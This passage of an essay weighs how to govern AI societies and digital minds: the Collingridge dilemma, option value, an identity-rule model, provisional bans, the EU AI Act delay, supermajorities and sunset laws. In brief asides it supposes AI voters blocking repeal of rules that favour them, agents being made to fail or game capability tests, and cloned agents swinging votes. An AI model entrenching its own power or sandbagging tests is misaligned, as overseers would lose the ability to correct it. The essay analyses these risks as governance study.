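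Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but people who cite it tend to neglect them, as Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). He wanted decision-makers to ask what it would cost to correct a mistake, which he called the control cost, and to prefer options where that cost was low. He favoured many small units of production over a few huge ones, even if the latter were cheaper to run, and advised against any decision that people cannot take in small steps. A registry could follow this advice by first requiring verified identities only from publishers of payment skills, then extending the rule if it worked.

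Waiting alone won't produce the missing knowledge. Robert Kehoe was the main authority on lead in the 1930s, and his findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure. Collingridge worried that a few experts could dominate a field in this way, and that experts tend to serve the organisations that commission their work. If the companies that run agent markets also employ most of the people who study them, we might learn less from ten years of waiting than from one year of independent research.

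Genus and Stirling also criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to work out in advance whom a technology will affect, or how to give those people influence over more powerful interests. Working out who is affected is even harder for an AI society, because nobody knows whether the agents themselves should be included.

Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its strongest versions imply. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new engine may emit pollutants that chemists already understand, so regulators can predict much of the damage. In other cases, people know little about the risk but have unusually strong control over the technology. It is hard to predict how a nuclear plant might fail, but there are few plants, competent organisations run them, and almost everybody accepts that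 they need several layers of protection.

Parson finds that regulators struggle most when the way a technology does harm is new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. Regulators also struggle when the harm depends mainly on how people respond to the technology, or when one name covers so many different things that rules miss their target. Parson counts "artificial intelligence" as one such name.

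By these criteria, some rules for AI societies need not wait. Banks and marketplaces have long dealt with cheats who discard one identity and return under another, so a designer could reasonably commit to an identity rule this year. The same designer could still refuse to commit to rules on shared aims or deletion, because how a thousand agents might develop shared aims is much less familiar, and nobody knows whether deleting a digital mind would harm it.

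Regulators have often acted late and still succeeded. For example, they let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they began cutting emissions. Parson counts this as a success only if the environment does not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime, so such cases are a poor guide to irreversible decisions.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a way to value postponing an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and nobody can restore it afterwards. They showed that someone who ignores the chance to learn more will undervalue preservation, even if they are indifferent to risk. Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting quasi-option value, or often just option value.

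OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. If the government waits one period and the forest turns out to be valuable, preserving it is worth 320 in total. If the forest turns out to be worth little, preserving it is worth 60 in total, but clearing it then is worth 140. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200. Preserving it forever is worth 190 on average, so a government that had to decide today would clear it. But waiting is worth 230 on average, because the government could then preserve a valuable forest and clear a poor one. The quasi-option value is 230 minus 200, or 30.

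This result requires uncertainty, an action that people cannot undo, and a real prospect of learning something that would change the decision. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. The value of waiting may also be modest. A 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that its effect mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries.

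Unlike a forest, which will still be there next year if nobody cuts it down, an AI society may change while its founders study it. Climate policy has the same difficulty. A government that delays may avoid spending money on measures it turns out not to need, but warming continues in the meantime, and some of the damage is permanent. The founders of an AI society likewise have to weigh the risk of committing to a bad rule against the risk that a default arrangement becomes permanent while they wait.

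### A model of committing, waiting and revising

The following model uses invented numbers and is not Arrow and Fisher's. The founders of an agent market must choose between two identity rules. The right rule is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing, and the rule they now favour has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they adopt it permanently, the expected value is 60.

If they wait, evidence will show them which rule is right, but the delay costs 10. There is also a probability *h* that the market settles into a default before the evidence arrives. The default is right half the time, so it is worth 50 on average. The expected value of waiting is

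(1 − *h*) × 100 + *h* × 50 − 10 = 90 − 50*h*.

Waiting is better than permanent commitment if *h* is below 0.6. The founders can accept a considerable risk of losing control because they learn so much by waiting if they keep control.

They could also adopt their best guess now and keep the power to change it. Let *r* be the chance that they correct the rule if it is wrong. Their guess is wrong 40 per cent of the time, so the expected value is 60 + 40*r*. A revisable rule is better than waiting if *r* exceeds 0.75 − 1.25*h*. If *h* is 0.3, for example, waiting is worth 75, and *r* must exceed 0.375.

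| Chance that a default settles first (*h*) | Value of waiting | Chance of correction (*r*) above which a revisable rule is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 85 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 0 |

In this model, a revisable rule is never worse than a permanent one, because founders who never manage to correct a mistake still get 60. It does best when defaults in the market settle quickly but people can still replace them. But whatever makes defaults settle quickly may also make a wrong rule hard to correct. If *h* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.1, waiting is worth 65, a revisable rule 64 and permanent commitment 60. The choice between waiting and a revisable rule then hardly matters, and the founders would do better to try to lower *h* or raise *r*, for example by making the rule easier to amend.

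Nobody has measured *h* or *r* for a real AI society, but they clearly differ between rules. ClawHub replaced its policy of not reviewing skills within months, so *r* for that kind of rule looks high and a registry might as well start with its best guess. Votes for AI systems are at the other extreme, because in the voting example *r* falls close to zero once AI voters can block repeal. A country that has not yet granted the votes can keep studying the question. Identity systems are harder to judge, because a market will probably adopt one even if nobody designs it, and agents with established ratings will then resist a change.

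### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that waiting reveals the right answer. Suppose waiting only raises the founders' chance of being right from 60 to 70 per cent. Even if there is no risk of a default settling first, waiting is then worth 70 − 10 = 60, the same as committing today. Anyone who recommends waiting should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and how.

Founders can learn some things about a rule only by using it, such as whether agents will abuse an appeals procedure. They could try the procedure on a small part of the market, but the model allows only full adoption or none. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that some conclusions about option value need modifying when people can choose among many levels of development instead of all or nothing.

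The model also assumes that correcting a mistake recovers the full benefit and has no downside. If founders discover a mistake only after half the possible benefit is lost, each correction is worth 50 instead of 100. At *h* = 0.3, *r* must exceed 0.75 for a revisable rule to beat waiting. The power to revise could also lead somebody to replace the right rule with the wrong one. If there is a 10 per cent chance of this, the required *r* rises from 0.375 to 0.525.

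If a wrong rule is much worse than useless, say worth −200, permanent commitment has an expected value of −20, and waiting is better as long as *h* is below about 0.73. However bad the wrong rule is, this threshold never rises above 0.8, because the default could be wrong too. The risk of a terrible mistake is therefore a reason to wait only if the default is unlikely to settle first or unlikely to be just as terrible.

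Finally, the model assumes that the founders want to correct their mistakes. They may have little interest in correcting a rule that benefits them but harms newcomers. In the same market, *r* could then be high for mistakes that hurt the people in charge and low for mistakes that hurt everyone else.

### When to start governing digital minds

In the model, the founders do nothing about *h* while they wait. In practice, people can sometimes stop a default from settling while they learn. The most direct way to do this with digital minds is not to create any, which the philosopher Bradford Saad favours, at least for the near term.

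One reason is that protecting people from AI systems can conflict with treating the systems well. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that if people create AI systems that matter morally, it will be extremely challenging to avoid both endangering people and mistreating the systems. For example, repeatedly resetting an AGI to keep it loyal might protect humans but wrong the AGI.

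In *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance*, Saad argues that governance could come too early or too late. In 1956, when the term "artificial intelligence" was new, people would presumably have laughed at a proposal to govern digital minds, and there were no serious candidates to govern. Governance would be too late if people had already created digital minds and mistreated them on a large scale. He does not say when between these extremes it should begin.

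Saad thinks it would be unwise to rely on trial and error before working out goals and strategy. A bad start could discredit the whole effort, experiments take time, and there may be little time before the stakes are high. He also worries about early errors "casting a long shadow". In the model's terms, he suspects *r* is low for early decisions about digital minds, so a rule its authors call revisable may prove hard to revise.

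He also describes how adopting a good rule can make it stop working. Suppose the law protects an AI system from arbitrary deletion if its architecture has a feature that usually accompanies consciousness. Companies that want to delete systems freely would then try to remove the feature while keeping the systems' abilities. The feature might soon stop being a reliable sign of consciousness. Regulators would have to keep revising the test, so there may be no right answer that they could wait for and then make permanent.

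All this makes research valuable, but Saad estimates that fewer than ten full-time researchers on digital minds pay close attention to governance. Waiting to commit does little good if hardly anyone uses the time to learn.

### A ban with conditions for ending it

Saad's *Three kinds of digital minds governance* distinguishes preventive governance, which aims to stop people from creating digital minds; protective governance, which aims to prevent mistreatment of those that exist; and integrative governance, which aims to give them a place in society. His *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* argues for prevention that lasts only while certain conditions hold.

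He mainly argues that the reasons for prevention may disappear. Few people now show moral concern for digital minds, and even those people know little about what would be good for digital minds. Prevention is also easier to design than a system to protect them, and he expects it to face less political opposition. But people could become more concerned, science could advance, and governments could get better at protecting digital minds. If all that happened, continued prevention would need a new justification.

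Saad groups the conditions that might end prevention into four classes, which a law could combine:

| Class of condition | Examples |
|---|---|
| Risk reduction | Low risk of large-scale digital suffering, of violations of digital minds' rights, or of interference with AI safety |
| Technological | Reliable monitoring of digital minds' welfare, plentiful computing power, or aligned AGI |
| Epistemic | Good evidence about which systems are digital minds, what their interests are, and whether their lives would go well |
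| Societal | Democratic support, institutions able to protect digital minds, or international agreements on their treatment |

He has no settled view on which of them to choose, but he does say what the choice should depend on. Conditions should be stricter if it would be hard to return to prevention afterwards. Returning need not mean destroying anyone, because a government could protect existing digital minds while forbidding new ones. The conditions also depend on what comes next, since giving digital minds a full place in society would take more preparation than only preventing cruelty to them. And somebody has to be able to tell when a condition has been met, so a law might require a specified level of agreement among experts rather than "enough knowledge of consciousness".

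### Objections to the ban

Some people would object that prevention should never end. Anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to create new people, could extend their arguments to digital minds. Saad replies that they might still accept provisional prevention as a compromise, because the alternative at present is no governance. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a forum post, quotes the institute's declaration that developers should not design AI systems to deserve personhood. The quoted principle sets no condition for ending this restriction.

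Others doubt that a ban could work. In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad accepts that a total, worldwide ban would currently be difficult or impossible to achieve. He suggests that governments could instead ban particular kinds of digital minds, or adopt local or temporary bans. But a local ban might only move the work to another country. A ban on particular kinds requires a way to recognise them, and a company might create a digital mind without knowing it. If regulators prohibited a measurable feature, developers could remove it and keep whatever made it matter. Prohibiting every agent with a memory and long-term goals would outlaw much useful software that probably has no interests.

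A ban could also cause a much larger loss than the 10 used for delay in the model. If digital minds would have good lives, each year of the ban means fewer such lives, and people also lose whatever those minds would have done for them. This objection is weak while nobody can tell whether the lives would be good, but it gets stronger as evidence accumulates.

A temporary ban might also become permanent. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. This was a clear technological exit condition, but nearly fifty years later nobody had met it. It depended on the federal government, which the ban did not restrict and which could not settle on a permanent site for the waste.

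A ban on digital minds could be even harder to end. Companies whose products depended on AI systems having no rights might oppose ending it, and the digital minds who would benefit could not campaign for change because they would not exist. The ban could also prevent the research needed to decide whether to end it, if scientists had to study an actual digital mind to learn what its interests were. Saad similarly suggests that people might have to create some digital minds to inform, or take part in, the deliberation about humanity's future.

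But temporary bans do sometimes end. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with new safeguards. Parson notes that public funding gave the authorities strong control over research, and that the researchers belonged to small, closely connected networks. The researchers also wanted to resume their work, which gave them a strong reason to settle the safety questions. He admits that nobody can be sure whether they had assessed the risk well or were lucky.

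Asilomar suggests that a ban is easier to end if the people it restricts can help meet the exit condition. But AI companies would gain from declaring the condition met too soon, and they have far more money at stake than the biologists had. Saad proposes a mechanism for adjusting the conditions as evidence changes. This would help if a condition turned out to be impossible to meet or irrelevant, but whoever controlled the mechanism could also end the ban early or prolong it indefinitely.

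### The European Union's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act offers some evidence about whether premature rules become fixed. *The closing window for AI governance*, a 2025 essay from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warned that the Act risked being premature and could lock institutions into a path that did not fit AI's development. It added that the Act had taken more than three years to pass and would be difficult to amend. Yet the essay also argued that the opportunity to set up basic governance was shrinking, so it presents both sides of Collingridge's dilemma.

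The Act entered into force in August 2024 and was due to apply in stages. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have applied. It postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

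The fear that the Act would be hard to amend therefore looks exaggerated, at least for its timetable, which lawmakers changed in about eight months. According to the regulation, they postponed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that had to supervise companies. The delay shows the problem with setting a date before the institutions needed to meet it exist. The duties had never applied, so lawmakers weren't responding to experience with them, and the delay is little evidence of whether the duties are good.

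The amendment delayed only some of the Act's rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the existing prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models continued to apply. Lawmakers also added prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They could delay some rules and tighten others in the same law because the Act had always consisted of separate commitments.

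Postponement may still have lasting effects. The regulation confirms that a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged. A company that puts a new recruitment tool on the market in November 2027 could sell it under this exemption for years, whereas under the old timetable the tool would have had to comply from the start. Many AI products change too often for the exemption to last long, but it is a small example of a default becoming established while lawmakers wait.

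The delay also hurt companies that had prepared for August 2026, and it may lead others to expect another postponement and put off preparing. People have less reason to adapt to a rule that lawmakers can easily revise, which helps if the rule is wrong but makes a good rule less effective.

For an AI society, the comparison has two important limits. The European Union has a legislature whose decisions bind every company in its market, while an open population of agents may have no equivalent. The change to the high-risk duties also gave companies more time, which many of them wanted. The Act's flexibility would face a harder test if lawmakers found after 2027 that one of those duties was too weak and had to strengthen it despite opposition from companies that had already built their products around the weaker version.

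## Amendment rules, expiry dates and the case for some permanence

Making rules easy to revise can discourage investment, because people plan around rules. Suppose a developer could spend $50,000 building a payment skill for a registry that takes 10 per cent of the skill's earnings. Once the skill exists, the registry could raise its fee to 40 per cent, and the developer would have to pay or write off the work. A developer who expects this won't build the skill, so the registry loses too. The registry would do better if it could make a binding promise not to raise the fee.

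### Why some rules should resist change

The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that English kings had the registry's problem. Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors in 1672, and nobody could make him resume. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and a king could no longer default on his own authority, which the paper argues allowed the Crown to borrow more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s. The economic historian Gregory Clark found no matching change in the returns on private property, so the benefit may have been confined to the government's own borrowing.

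The philosopher Jon Elster called this kind of self-restraint precommitment. His model in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is Ulysses, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast because he knows he will be tempted later. A registry's managers might likewise freeze their fees for two years because they know they will be tempted to raise them. Elster became more doubtful in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he observed that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind their opponents and successors. This is a reason to check whom a restriction binds when founders describe it as self-restraint.

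Minorities also need rules that a majority cannot easily change. If 100 publishers have each left a $1,000 deposit with a registry, 60 of them could vote to confiscate the other 40 deposits and gain about $667 each. A two-thirds requirement would stop these 60, but 70 publishers could still confiscate the deposits of the other 30 and gain about $429 each. A small minority, which in an AI society might be the humans, therefore needs a right that no vote on deposits can override.

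Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in their Forethought essay, give a reason for some permanence that applies even to someone who wants to keep everything open. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will eventually enter one. For example, if there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a majority makes some bad rule irrevocable, the chance that this happens within a century is about 63 per cent. Some stability may therefore be necessary to prevent a worse kind. They add that building an institution open only to votes and moral reflection might require some of the same methods as locking in particular values.

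This suggests that the rules most worth protecting are those that allow later correction, such as the right to vote on amendments or to criticise the people in charge. The case for protecting a posting limit is much weaker.

### A pledge that its author could drop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how little a promise binds a company that can rewrite it. In the original policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

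The pledge had lasted less than two and a half years. To change the policy, Anthropic's board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, but it did not need the agreement of any customer, competitor or regulator.

The change may have been sensible, since a company that pauses alone might only hand the lead to less careful competitors, and a policy on a fast-moving technology will need revision. But the pledge mattered most when the company had a lot to lose by pausing, and competition is one of the main reasons it would. A competitor that had slowed down because it trusted the pledge would have had no remedy when the pledge changed.

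Anthropic could have made some parts of the policy harder to change than others. For example, it could have let its staff rewrite the safety tests freely, but required six months' public notice or the consent of an outside body before the pause could be dropped. Notice alone would have given governments and competitors time to respond. The founders of an AI society can likewise decide how hard each rule should be to change.

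### Supermajorities

The usual way to make a rule resist change is to require a supermajority to amend it. Ginsburg and Melton (2014) report in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* that the most common threshold in national constitutions is two thirds of the legislature.

A higher threshold blocks good amendments as well as harmful ones. In the following example, nine agents vote on a market's rules, and each has a 70 per cent chance of judging an amendment correctly.

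| Votes needed | Good amendment passes | Harmful amendment passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% |
| Any number, if all nine always judge alike | 70% | 30% |

In the first three rows, the agents make their mistakes independently. Requiring six votes instead of five then blocks three quarters of the harmful amendments that would have passed and about a fifth of the good ones, which may be a worthwhile trade for a rule that protects people. In the last row, the agents are nine copies of one system and share their mistakes, as the copied judges might. A harmful amendment then passes 30 per cent of the time even if the charter requires unanimity, so a supermajority does not protect against these errors.

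An owner who does want to cheat can gain votes by copying an agent. In a market of 300 independent agents with a two-thirds rule, an owner could block an amendment that everyone else wanted by adding 151 copies, and could pass one that nobody else wanted by adding 600. With a 90 per cent threshold, passing an amendment would take 2,700 copies, but blocking one would take only 34. A high threshold therefore makes it easier for an owner who likes the current rules to keep them.

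The market could count owners instead of agents, or close the electoral roll before anyone proposes an amendment. It could also require separate majorities among developers, owners and users. But giving equal weight to groups of unequal size can let a small minority block an amendment. Amendments to the American Constitution need the approval of three quarters of the states, regardless of their populations. Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments* recounts that Justice Antonin Scalia once calculated that less than 2 per cent of the population could block an amendment.

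Some online communities use quadratic voting to let people show how strongly they feel about a proposal. Casting *n* votes costs *n*² credits, so one person pays 100 credits for ten votes, but someone posing as ten people can cast one vote as each and pay only ten. Ruan recommends the method as a defence against domination by the rich, but acknowledges that attackers with false identities have exploited it at Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that funds open-source software. Quadratic voting would work badly in any AI society that could not tell a new member from a copy.

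Norway combines its two-thirds threshold with a delay. One parliament receives a proposed amendment and another, elected later, decides on it, so voters can intervene in between. Agents could hold two elections within a minute, so if an amendment affects humans, designers should measure the delay in human time, even if the agents find it absurdly long. Ruan proposes time-locks, which similarly stop a constitutional change from taking effect until a set period has passed.

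### What makes constitutions last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend. They studied national constitutions since 1789, which lasted 17 years on average, though later work put the figure at 19. About 7 per cent lasted less than two years, and only an estimated 19 per cent survive to fifty years. In their statistical model, a constitution has a 70 per cent chance of reaching fifty if it is one standard deviation easier to amend than average, and a 13 per cent chance if it is one standard deviation harder.

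Their explanation is that leaders who cannot amend a constitution may get rid of it. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and wrote another. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments lifting the limits that barred them from running again, and their countries' constitutions survived. A constitution can last a long time because powerful people can change it whenever they want, so its age is a poor measure of how well it protects anyone.

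Norway's constitution of 1814 is a strong example of the benefits of flexibility. Ginsburg and Melton cite a count of 316 amendments in 67 different years. At first only property holders and civil servants could vote. Amendments extended the vote to all men over 25 in 1898, except those who received social benefits, and to all women in 1913. The American Constitution has lasted even longer, despite being very hard to amend. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 although she smoked and ate about two pounds of chocolate a week. They do not recommend the American Constitution as a model for making a constitution last.

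These are correlations, and politicians who trust one another might both amend their constitution often and see no need to replace it. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton themselves concluded that a country's "amendment culture", or how readily it tends to amend, predicts change better than the amendment rule does. India has amended its constitution more than a hundred times since 1950, while Spain had amended its 1978 constitution only three times by 2024, although on one measure the two are about equally easy to amend. But *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* raises the possibility that the rules help to create the culture. If amendment is nearly impossible, people may stop considering it.

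The warning about rigidity is probably more useful to an AI society than the percentages. Elkins and his colleagues expect a rigid constitution to do tolerably well when change is slow and badly when it is fast. If a registry quadruples in size within a year, its founders should assume that members will abandon a charter they cannot adapt. A low amendment threshold raises *r*, the earlier model's term for the chance of correcting a wrong rule, only if members are in the habit of amending the charter.

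### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions protect certain principles from amendment. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 allows most amendments if two thirds of each legislative chamber agree. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaks this rule.

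The protection depends on how judges read it. A 1968 amendment allowed the authorities to open people's mail and tap their telephones without telling them afterwards, and let a body appointed by parliament review complaints in place of the courts. In 1970 the Constitutional Court upheld the amendment on a narrow reading of Article 79(3), with three judges dissenting. Honduran judges went further. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and declared that limit unamendable, but in 2015 the Supreme Court held that it did not apply, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

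A clause that nobody may amend can also protect the wrong people. Fiji's 2013 constitution forbids any amendment to the provisions that grant immunity to those who took part in the country's coups. The American Constitution barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves, though that bar expired in 1808.

Software could enforce an unamendable rule exactly as written. This would prevent a scheming president from having the rule read narrowly, but it would also prevent a judge from reading it narrowly when circumstances had made it cruel. This is a good reason to keep the list of unamendable rules very short. The best candidate may be a ban on amendments that would abolish the members' power to make further amendments, because a society that regretted this ban could still change almost everything else.

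### Jefferson's nineteen years

A rule with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters renew it, whereas an ordinary rule stays until its opponents repeal it. The classic argument for expiry dates is in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789.

Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living, so the dead have no right to bind them. He concluded that a law should last only until a majority of the adults alive at its adoption have died. He calculated how long that takes from mortality tables by the French naturalist Buffon. In a stable population with 23,994 births a year, there would be 348,417 people over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He therefore argued that every constitution, law and public debt should end after 19 years.

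Jefferson anticipated the objection that each generation can repeal whatever it dislikes. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal, so a law with a time limit is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose any bill needs the approval of three bodies, and each independently approves 60 per cent of bills. About 22 per cent of bills then pass, so an old law has a 78 per cent chance of surviving if its opponents must pass a repeal, but a 22 per cent chance if its supporters must pass a renewal.

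In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison argued that the obstacles that prevent the repeal of bad laws would also prevent the renewal of good ones. Most property rights depend on laws, so property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would fight over the new terms. A government that had to be re-established every 19 years might lose the respect that comes with age, create factions that would not otherwise exist, or lapse altogether.

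Madison also disputed the principle, arguing that the living inherit improvements as well as debts, and that a debt taken on to repel an invader may benefit people not yet born. He thought the living consent to old laws tacitly by not opposing them. Without tacit consent, even majority rule would fail, since nobody asks each new adult to agree to be bound by the majority.

Madison's practical objections are very strong against a single expiry date for everything, but weaker against expiry dates for particular rules. He accepted that the principle could sometimes help curb unjust burdens. A forum's posting limit could lapse for a week with little harm. If a market's identity system lapsed, nobody would know who owed what to whom, so its charter should name a fallback until members agree on a replacement. Tacit consent, however, means much less in an AI society, because developers can train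 agents not to object.

### What sunset reviews have achieved

American states have tried a milder version of Jefferson's idea since 1976, when Colorado passed the first law under which agencies close unless the legislature renews them. States closed about 13 per cent of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*. Texas closed about the same share. Most of those agencies were minor, and many closed in the early years.

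Renewal was therefore the usual result. The figure doesn't show how many of these agencies legislators would have closed anyway, or how many survivors they reformed. According to the same article, an agency and its lobbyists can normally stop a reform bill in committee, but a sunset review lets critics raise any subject, so a review may be worth holding even if it ends in renewal.

The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the first reviews removed a backlog of low-value agencies, after which the remaining agencies learned how to survive and the process became routine. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* is more positive, claiming a proven record of abolishing unnecessary agencies and lowering spending, but the commission runs the Texas reviews and so is judging its own work.

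A Mercatus Center report lists five states that had repealed their sunset laws by 2009 and one, Rhode Island, whose programme was inactive. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* records that another state ended automatic expiry in 1992, so agencies there again continue unless a bill closes them, which is the advantage Jefferson had wanted to remove.

Congress has had a similar experience with surveillance. Sixteen provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because the two chambers and the president could not agree on terms.

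A dispute in Texas in 2017 showed that Madison was right to worry about factions. The state's medical board, which licenses doctors, was due to close unless the legislature passed a routine bill to extend it. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up the bill to force a special session on unrelated measures, including restrictions on which toilets transgender people could use. He got the session, and legislators then renewed the board. The more essential a rule is, the more leverage its expiry date gives to anyone who wants to extract an unrelated concession.

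A scheduled convention avoids that danger because nothing lapses if it fails. Jefferson moved towards this idea in 1816, when he asked for a "solemn opportunity" to revise the constitution every nineteen or twenty years, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Thomas Jefferson and Dangers Past* relates. Fourteen American states now have to ask their voters at set intervals whether to call a convention, and voters usually say no. In New York, 83 per cent voted no in 2017 after public-sector unions warned that a convention might remove their pension protections. Scalia likewise opposed a national convention because no one could know what it would produce. Scheduled reviews limited to a few named rules would be less alarming, but whoever chose the list could leave out the rules that most needed reviewing.

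### Expiry and review in fast populations

Jefferson's 19-year term would make little sense in an AI society, and neither would his method of calculating it, under which a law expires once most of its first subjects are dead. If agents never die, the law never expires. A better rule is that a law expires once its first subjects are a minority of the members. This gives the same term as Jefferson's method in the stable population he assumed, but only a month in a population that doubles every month and loses nobody. Moltbook's registrations nearly quadrupled between March and October 2026, so if growth was steady, March's members were a minority in less than four months.

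A charter could instead schedule reviews by counting interactions, since a rule that agents have used ten million times has produced plenty of evidence, however old it is. Suppose a market has 1,000 agents that each make ten trades a day, and its charter requires a review every ten million trades. If the market never grows, the first review will come after about two years and nine months. If the population doubles every month, the first review will come after about five months, the second a month later, and the third only about two weeks after that. Members would soon be reviewing the same rule every day. The charter could avoid this by requiring a review each time the total grows tenfold. In the growing market, the first review would still come at ten million trades, after about five months, and the second a little over three months later.

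Capability may be the most relevant measure, but it is the hardest to use. A rule written for agents that can barely follow a contract might be useless or oppressive for agents that can draft one. The charter could end the rule when the typical member passes a certain test, but an owner who liked the rule could have their agents fail, and one who disliked it could train agents to pass without making them more capable. Anyone who wants a rule to expire early could similarly inflate a population count by registering a few thousand idle accounts.

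Several triggers together would be harder to manipulate than one. A rule might come up for review after two years, after a doubling of verified members or after a large rise in tested capability, whichever came first, but never twice within three months. The two-year limit would still trigger a review if the population stopped growing. The minimum gap would give human reviewers time to read the evidence.

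Lapses in the rules are also more dangerous when agents interact quickly. If they interact a hundred times as fast as people, one day without a rule gives them the equivalent of more than three months to exploit the gap. Members should therefore vote on renewal well before a rule ends. Contracts signed under the old rule should also keep its protection, which would address part of Madison's worry about property.

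Measured events can trigger a review at any time. Ruan proposes a compulsory review of an AI society's constitution after every governance incident. He also suggests having software sample agents' behaviour continuously and call in human reviewers when that behaviour moves too far from what the society's stated values imply. People would then decide whether to revise the values.

These triggers are useful only if they are selective. If a society monitors ten measures every day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, reviewers will face about 36 false alarms a year. They would probably start approving the existing rules without much thought, as happened with some sunset reviews. Stricter triggers would produce fewer false alarms but miss slow harms, and no trigger can detect a harm that nobody thought to measure. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an incident, and a registry's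 managers may prefer not to find one.

### Who amends the amendment rule?

All these devices depend on the rules about who can change them. Hungary's constitution had required since 1995 that four fifths of parliament agree on the procedure for writing a new one. But two thirds of parliament could amend the constitution, including that requirement. In 2010 the Fidesz party and its ally won about 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats. They deleted the four-fifths rule, and the next year they passed a new constitution without opposition votes. It left many important subjects to laws that only a two-thirds majority could change, so a later government with an ordinary majority could not undo those laws alone.

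A charter can close this gap by making the amendment rule as hard to change as the provisions it protects, so that repealing a four-fifths requirement takes a four-fifths vote. It can also require that any proposal to raise a threshold pass by the higher margin it would set, which would stop a temporary two-thirds majority from imposing a nine-tenths requirement on everyone who came later. But someone has to adopt these safeguards first, and may do so just after winning.

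Using an amendment rule to change itself also raises a logical puzzle. Suppose legislators use a rule that requires two thirds of the votes to adopt a new one that requires three quarters. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that this cannot be valid, because the new rule takes its authority from the old one while contradicting it. The philosopher Peter Suber replied in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) that legal systems do this anyway, and that the result is law if officials and the public accept it as law. *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that every rule in the US Constitution can be amended. The Constitution says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but on this view reformers could first repeal that clause and then take away the vote.

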